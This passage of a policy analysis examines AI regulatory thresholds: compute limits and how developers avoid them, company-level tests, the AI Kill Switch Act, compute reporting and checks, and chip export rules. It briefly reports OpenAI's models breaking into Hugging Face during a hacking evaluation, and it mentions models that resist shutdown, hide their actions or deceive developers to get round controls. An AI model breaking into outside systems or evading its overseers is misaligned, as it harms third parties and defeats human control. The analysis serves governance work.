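Heim and Koessler also claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a weaker and therefore safer model. If so, a company that cuts its training run to stay under the threshold roughly achieves the law's purpose. But they limit the claim to a given design and training method, and developers can change both.

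In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four ways developers could avoid a compute threshold. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that a threshold rewards developers for getting their models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Pistillo and Villalobos still want to repair thresholds.

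The first route is heavy fine-tuning. A developer with a model just below the threshold could fine-tune it instead of training a bigger one, and Biden's order did not make clear whether the extra compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once the compute used for fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They suggested counting it above 15%. The EU and California now count all the compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own model, which closes this route. An outsider in the EU can still add up to a third of the original compute without becoming responsible for the model.

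Reusing an existing model is harder to deal with. Besides distillation, a developer can use an old model to guide the early training of a new one, or carry over earlier training results. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can cut the compute a model needs by up to a factor of ten, and they recommend that regulators account for the saving. On that basis, the rival's small model, at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, might count as 3.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the EU's presumption. The Commission's later guidelines instead left out the teacher's compute. This has some merit, because distillation is an ordinary way of making cheap models, and most of them are far from the frontier.

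A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the new size from scratch. If the larger model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a 20% saving would make that equivalent to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, which is below the American threshold. A 76% saving would make it equivalent to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold. A regulator who adjusted for the saving would have to decide which percentage applied to each model, and the developer could no longer work out by multiplication whether its model crossed the threshold.

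The fourth route is to use less compute in training and more when the model answers. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they think that using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They warn that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings.

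By the first of those figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might sometimes perform like one trained with 10²⁶. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved one costs between $1 and $10. A company serving millions of people would find that expensive, but someone who needs one answer to a dangerous question could easily pay it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators also consider the compute used to produce answers. Unlike training compute, however, this amount isn't fixed for a given model. The same weights can use little compute for one answer and much more for another, and when Tarn plans its training run, it can't know how much its customers will eventually spend on each answer.

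### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods would make a compute threshold less effective even if nobody tried to evade it. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the same as the American threshold. If methods become three times more efficient each year, the same capability will take a third of that compute after one year and a ninth after two.

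| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

At Tarn's price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. Two years later, the same capability would cost roughly $15 million at the slowest of these rates and $500,000 at the fastest. At the fastest rate, a capability that few organisations could afford at first would become affordable to a great many.

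Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. Their 95% interval ran from five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They measured how well models predict text and did not include improvements from post-training. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to show a faster decline, but developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. Some small models also owe their scores to distillation from larger ones, so their low compute figures may leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

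Efficiency gains affect leading developers differently from those behind them. The leading companies also use the better methods, but most have used the savings to train more capable models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A company that keeps expanding its largest runs at close to that rate will stay above a fixed threshold however efficient it becomes. The models that fall below the threshold come from companies a year or two behind. A fixed threshold can therefore remain a good way to find the first company to reach a dangerous capability, but it gets steadily worse at finding those that reach it later.

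### GPT-5 and the models that follow the leaders

Leading developers do not always use more compute for each new model, however. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the considerably more capable GPT-5 in August. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks computing trends, concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute, though OpenAI hasn't published either figure. OpenAI probably chose to do more post-training on a smaller base model, instead of waiting to do the same with a huge one, because post-training had begun to bring larger gains for the money.

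Both models were very probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the case poses little problem for the EU's threshold. It is a bigger problem for the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, because the weaker model could be above it and the stronger one below. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had scaled up post-training and wanted a bigger base model. If they were right, GPT-5 was a temporary exception, but it still shows that a threshold set close to the training compute of the leading models can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one.

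The EU's compute threshold would not have identified DeepSeek's R1, whose weights the company published in January 2025. DeepSeek had made R1 from its V3 model, mainly through reinforcement learning, and reported that it was comparable on mathematics and coding to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first previewed four months before. Training V3 had used a third of the threshold amount, and nothing suggests that the additional training tripled the total. R1 might still have qualified under the EU's definition on capability, if the Commission decided that it matched the most advanced models.

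R1 is part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate depends on the choice of tests, and open-weight models can lag further on practical work than on benchmarks. But even a one-year gap would be short compared with the time a legislature needs to change a law.

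The EU excuses developers of open models from some paperwork if they charge nothing and meet licensing conditions, but not if the model is classed as posing systemic risk. The developer of a capable open model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may therefore have the lightest duties of all, even though no one can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

Testing the largest models is still useful. If tests show that Tarn-3 can help a novice make a weapon, the government learns that cheaper and less restricted models will probably be able to do the same within months or a year or two, and it can use that time to prepare. A compute threshold can provide this warning but can't stop the later models from arriving, and a law that relied on it to do so would create the false sense of security that Newsom worried about.

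### How many models, and which way to move the line

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none was known to have passed 10²⁶. The number of models above 10²⁵ has grown quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

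In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning gave a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected more models to cross these thresholds each year than the year before. A threshold covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year. These forecasts extrapolate from investment and computing trends, so a slump in spending or another change in training methods like the one behind GPT-5 would make them inaccurate.

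Whether 300 models is too many depends on what the law requires for each one. A regulator could manage that number if each developer only had to file a short notice. If the regulator had to read a detailed risk assessment for every model, it would spend most of its time on models that were no longer remarkable.

European governments have been arguing about the threshold since 2025. The Act requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't reopen the statute. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported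 a revision.

In February 2026 an internal Commission document listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This combination is unfortunate because raising the threshold would leave more capable models below it, and the Commission would have to designate them individually.

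By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation amending the Act on 27 July left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The consolidated text from that date keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these rules.

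Heim and Koessler give reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. It should rise if experience shows that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing means the rules cover companies that can't afford to comply. It should fall if better methods put a dangerous capability within reach of smaller training runs. They say the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope.

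Much of the disagreement comes from two different aims for the threshold, which a single number can't serve for long. If the aim is to track the most advanced models, whatever they can do, the threshold should rise as those models are trained with more compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests this aim. If the concern is a particular capability, such as helping with a biological attack, the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve, since a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears.

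Lowering the threshold to track a fixed level of danger soon becomes impractical. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to the Commission's 10²³ figure for ordinary general-purpose models in less than four years, and would then cover a large part of the industry. A threshold that rose automatically with the largest training run would cover few models, but Tarn would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and they rarely publish it. A regulator could instead announce a new threshold once a year, which would give companies a known figure to plan around.

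Hooker favours thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler are also open to adding other measures, particularly capability tests and user numbers. The EU Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. An added test would catch a model like R1 only after it had been trained, so it would work best alongside a compute threshold that applied before training. That threshold could then rise as frontier models used more compute without leaving all smaller models unexamined, provided the regulator had the staff to find them.

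## Covering companies instead of models

Legislators have to keep revising a compute threshold because developers keep changing how they make models. The companies at the frontier change more slowly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten of them in the United States. They argue for what they call entity-based regulation, in which the law covers each company as a whole and treats its models as one part of what the company does.

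### The case for covering the company

An AI product can be dangerous because of how its parts work together. Developers often combine several models and connect them to other software, called scaffolding. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable autonomous agent without unpublished knowledge of biological weapons, and the other has that knowledge but is much less capable. A regulator who examined each model separately might find neither alarming, although the two could be dangerous together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel pose a similar problem, because each may have been trained with too little compute to reach a threshold.

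Other risks, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee, have little to do with any particular model.

A law about models also has to define a new model. Tarn might adjust its weights every week and its scaffolding every day. If it must file a report for each new model, it needs to know which of these changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in the systems it was training, storing or offering. It would also report especially risky decisions between those regular reports. This would avoid having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, though somebody would still have to judge which capabilities were major.

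American regulators approve drugs one at a time but supervise banks and insurers largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to when the risk arises. Nothing a drug maker does later usually makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI resembles banking as long as the developer runs the model, since Tarn could weaken a safeguard or add a powerful tool long after release. The comparison is weaker if Tarn has published the model's weights, because it no longer controls how people run the model.

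Most of these arguments concern what a law should require, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that using a compute trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. They prefer a spending trigger partly because legislators without a technical background can understand company budgets more easily than training methods. Their sample threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research also counts spending planned for the current year, so the law could cover a new company before it had finished a model.

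Spending is not simple to measure either. The sample statute counts only research aimed at broadly capable models, with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical person's. A company would have to decide which of its projects had that aim, and how much of a data centre's cost to assign to research when the same chips also serve customers.

### Objections to size tests

A developer might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat such companies as one. Labour law, for example, can treat several firms as a single employer, and banking rules combine firms under common control. They add that with so few companies at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. This answer is convincing for subsidiaries, but not for a large investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it, because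 the investor and the laboratory are separate companies.

Another objection is that a company's size has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post about the bill that became California's frontier AI law, argues that a huge model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post concedes that compliance is expensive and that exempting small companies may stop the law from protecting established ones against competitors. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

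Ball and Ramakrishnan take this problem more seriously than evasion. They argue that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, the leading companies will still need supervision because they will meet new risks first. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure. A company test therefore misses developers that catch up cheaply, just as a compute threshold does.

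Size thresholds may also discourage growth, because a company just below the threshold takes on all the extra duties at once if it grows slightly. Economists call the resulting cluster of companies just below the threshold bunching. Out of Control cites France's 50-employee threshold as an example but gives no figures for its effect. An employer can stay below that threshold by not hiring a fiftieth person. Revenue is harder to hold down, especially for a developer that has to earn back the cost of a large training run. Bunching seems more likely under a threshold based on research spending, because a company sets its own research budget and has some influence over what it records as research.

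### Revenue and spending tests

California, New York and Illinois apply their rules in two steps. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, whether or not it came from AI. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's definitions almost word for word.

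The states started with other thresholds. An earlier version of California's bill used $100 million, according to BSA, a software industry group that wanted rules on high-risk uses instead. New York's original law covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

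About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to a count cited in Out of Control. Hardly any of them train frontier models, so the compute test excludes the rest. It also excludes a bank that builds a product on another company's model. New York's law does not treat such companies as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This gives large companies a small extra reason to license a model instead of training one.

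Anthropic (2026), which would itself be subject to the rules, proposed a different combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train if their yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The company's earlier proposal had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic Proposes New Transparency Framework for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill based on the newer framework in November 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

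Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, and the financial tests play a larger part in exempting small companies. A large developer whose best model stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, as GPT-5 may have done, would still be covered. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Congress is considering a third test in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, whether the company owns or rents its chips.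 At Tarn's price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The bill would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Unlike the state laws, it could cover a company that runs a model someone else trained. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the test as requiring the $500 million to come from a single system. If that is right, a model released in January could not bring its operator under the law until the following January, when the company might already have replaced it.

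The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so the figures might change. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

### Four companies

Suppose four companies each train a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cloud cost of $216 million.

| Company | State laws | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
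|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research | Basic duties only | Covered | Not covered |
| A supermarket chain's laboratory, with $40 billion in group sales, $50 million in AI revenue and $400 million in AI research spending | All duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| A foreign company that gives its weights away, with $2 billion in total revenue, $100 million in AI revenue and $600 million in AI research spending | All duties | Not covered | Probably not covered |
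| Tarn, which uses Tarn-3 only internally, earns $900 million from older models that cost less than $100 million each, and spends $1.2 billion on AI research | All duties, with some doubt in New York | Covered | Not covered |

The main weakness of a revenue test is that the states would not require a company like the start-up to publish a safety framework, even though it can buy the same chips with investors' money that a rival buys with sales revenue. Anthropic's spending test and the one Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted both solve this problem.

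The supermarket's laboratory has all the state duties because its parent's grocery sales count toward its revenue. That makes sense if the revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford to comply. But if the test is meant to measure how many people depend on a company's AI, only AI revenue is relevant, and the laboratory has very little.

The foreign company may have no office in the United States, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. California's definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy it, so a free download counts. A state may still find it hard to check the company's revenue or collect a fine. A download is probably not a hosted service under the Kill Switch Act, and the company earns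 little from the model anyway. An American cloud provider that earned $500 million from running the same model could come under the bill, but it could shut down only its own copy. A model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's V3 would fall below the compute or cost figure in all three columns.

Tarn's model counts under the California and Illinois laws because those laws define a frontier developer by whether it trains a model, not whether it releases one. It is less clear whether New York's law covers the model. Davis Wright Tremaine says the law covers developers who make their models available in the state, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says it covers models developed, deployed or operated there. Only the second description clearly includes a model that never leaves the company. Anthropic would have Tarn's risk reports cover an internal model if that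 model were substantially riskier than the public ones.

The Kill Switch Act does not cover Tarn because nobody outside the company can use Tarn-3 and Tarn's older models cost too little to train. If one older model had cost more than $100 million and earned more than $500 million, the Act would cover Tarn. It would then probably cover Tarn-3 as well, because the draft defines a covered system by its cost alone.

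### A breach outside the definition

OpenAI very probably meets the Kill Switch Act's tests, since it sells expensive models to a great many customers. In July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they announced their bill.

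Their bill would probably not have applied to the breach. An event counts as an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation. OpenAI would therefore have had no duty under the bill to report it, and the department could not have used it as grounds for an emergency order.

The gap is explained by the draft's date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes. An exclusion for testing is also reasonable, because developers try to make models resist shutdown or hide their actions in tests, and they would have less reason to look for such behaviour if every success counted as an incident.

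A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models reached another company's computers. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. The department would also have to show that the breach fitted one of the bill's categories, such as $100 million in damage or a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI could dispute that the goal was unintended, because its evaluation had prompted the models to hack.

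Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would apply, since it covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model. This seems a smaller problem, because the draft applies that condition to the company, and OpenAI offers other expensive systems to the public. The sponsors could fix the larger problem by excluding only what happens inside the test environment, so that an attack on an outside company would count however it began.

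## Reporting compute and training runs, and checking the reports

A government can apply a compute threshold only if it can find out how much compute each company used. Governments usually require companies to report it. Since a company could avoid a duty by underreporting, the government also needs a way to check the reports.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than a model's data and algorithms. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have known speeds. Finally, few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most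 of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC uses for its most advanced chips.

### The first federal scheme

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on AI models and large computing clusters. Companies had to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A large cluster meant machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second.

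Whether Tarn's cluster meets the second test may depend on the numerical precision used to measure chip speed, which the order did not specify. Tarn's 50,000 chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they reach 5 × 10¹⁹, half the threshold. But many AI chips run about twice as fast on less precise numbers, and at that speed the cluster would be almost exactly at the threshold.

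The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey of known developers in January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The order required information on how the company protected its training process and weights, who owned the weights, and what its red-team tests had found. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed.

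A quarterly report can arrive long after a training run crosses the reporting threshold. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of that speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the run starts on 5 January, it crosses the threshold on 3 February, and the report covering January to March arrives two months later.

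The proposal reduced this problem by also asking about plans for the next six months. A company that had decided on the run by autumn would have disclosed it in an earlier report. Commerce would still have learned too late about a run planned after filing. Even with advance notice, the 30 days allowed for answering questions were longer than the run.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. Commerce therefore had to connect every question to national defence. It argued, for example, that it needed safety test results because unreliable models would be of little use to makers of military equipment. The Act gives the government strong powers, such as inspecting a company's records and premises and taking sworn testimony, but it is an odd basis for a scheme that is partly about public safety.

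Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could start a similar scheme without a new statute. Trump signed his own order on advanced AI in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require them to be licensed.

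### Checking cloud customers

Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In January 2024, Commerce proposed giving providers 15 days to file a report after learning of such a transaction.

The proposal also required providers to verify customers' identities, since they can't report foreign customers without knowing who they are. It covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services as well. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), listed the records that resellers would have to keep on each foreign account holder, including name and address, source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in.

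These checks would have given the government information that didn't come from the developer. But they would not have produced a report on Tarn, which is American, or on any developer that trains in its own data centres. Commerce had not finalised this proposal either when Trump returned to office, although the idea of identity checks came from an order he had signed in January 2021.

### What developers must report now

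No general federal duty to report training runs has replaced Biden's scheme. The main reporting duties now come from the EU and American states.

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Report of a large training run | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
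| Report of a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's two-week reporting period starts when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be well before it does. The earlier start matters for fast runs. The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day, and if the two weeks started then, the developer could finish more than half the run before telling anyone. Developers budget compute in advance, so under the Act, they are expected to know earlier.

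The Act also requires a developer to record the compute it used in technical documents, which the Commission can demand. If the documents don't settle a question, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. A developer can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers, or for not answering. A company with $900 million in revenue, such as Tarn, could face a fine of $27 million.

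The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay." A developer that signs the code promises to file a first report within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

California's law, SB 53, requires different information. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used. A developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and the state may not find out if the developer is wrong.

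The law gives the state some information about models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The EU's duties mostly concern models on the European market, so Tarn might never have to notify the Commission about a model that only its engineers used.

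In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are supposed to check the claims, but most of the system for doing so has yet to be built. Singer and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity to assess models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

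OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face suggests that a company's models could break into another company's computers without the company clearly having to tell the state of California. California defines four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe. The breach injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. That exception might not help OpenAI, because its evaluation was testing the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. Even so, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this had materially increased catastrophic risk.

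SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones. The start-up from the previous section, with no revenue and a research budget of $1.5 billion, would have to report an incident but could not be fined under the law for failing to do so.

New York follows California's general design but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has similar reporting rules and also requires audits.

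### The 2026 rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the American government returned to monitoring cloud computing, this time through export controls. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips abroad, and data centres were built in south-east Asia to serve them.

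The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too. If a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

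The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch.

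At 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but they could do the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the American states' AI laws do, which makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power and not just to find the largest models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that an abandoned Biden-era rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

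Separate data centres count together if they share work and data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one model across them, because training requires the chips to exchange results constantly, but it could use them to run finished models or produce synthetic data.

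Enforcement depends on private companies checking one another. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already made licensed chip exports to China conditional on similar checks by the recipient.

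The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send the bureau detailed monthly reports. Those reports could gradually give the government a partial count of chips abroad.

It is uncertain whether the bureau has the authority for all this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside the export rules. The firm also notes that the bureau supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. The bureau now says that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

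### How to check a report

Suppose Tarn wants to avoid the American threshold and reports that Tarn-3 took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the true figure. A regulator has several ways to detect the false report, and they work best together.

When a developer rents its chips, cloud records are the most practical place to start, because providers already keep them for billing. They would show that Tarn had booked 108 million chip-hours. Tarn could answer that it had used half of them for failed experiments and serving customers. To refute that, the regulator would need more detailed records, such as the traffic between machines or Tarn's own training logs.

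Counting chips gives an upper limit on the computing a developer could have done. Running at full speed for 90 days, 50,000 chips could do 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator who knew only the number of chips could not rule out either the true figure or the false one. But if Tarn had claimed to own just 5,000 chips, its maximum would have been 3.9 × 10²⁵, and evidence of the other 45,000 would show that the claim was false. Manufacturers and customs offices hold some of the necessary records, but no complete register exists, and chips can be resold or smuggled. In 2024, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked Commerce to create a register of large groups of chips (Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*).

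Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of servers, networking and cooling may roughly double that, so Tarn's cluster would need around 70 megawatts. A power company would know about a customer of that size. Power data can show that a building holds more chips than its owner admitted, but they are much less useful for working out what the chips are doing. The pattern of use may help. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3.1, its demand could swing by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips paused and restarted together, though a company could disguise such swings by giving idle chips pointless work. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia has said it will make data centres disclose both chip imports and power use, which would let officials compare the two.

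Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and read the logs, but they would need enough expertise to recognise an edited log. Governments have long inspected banks and nuclear plants but have very little experience of inspecting training runs. The EU's powers over general-purpose models centre on documents and access to the model rather than on site visits.

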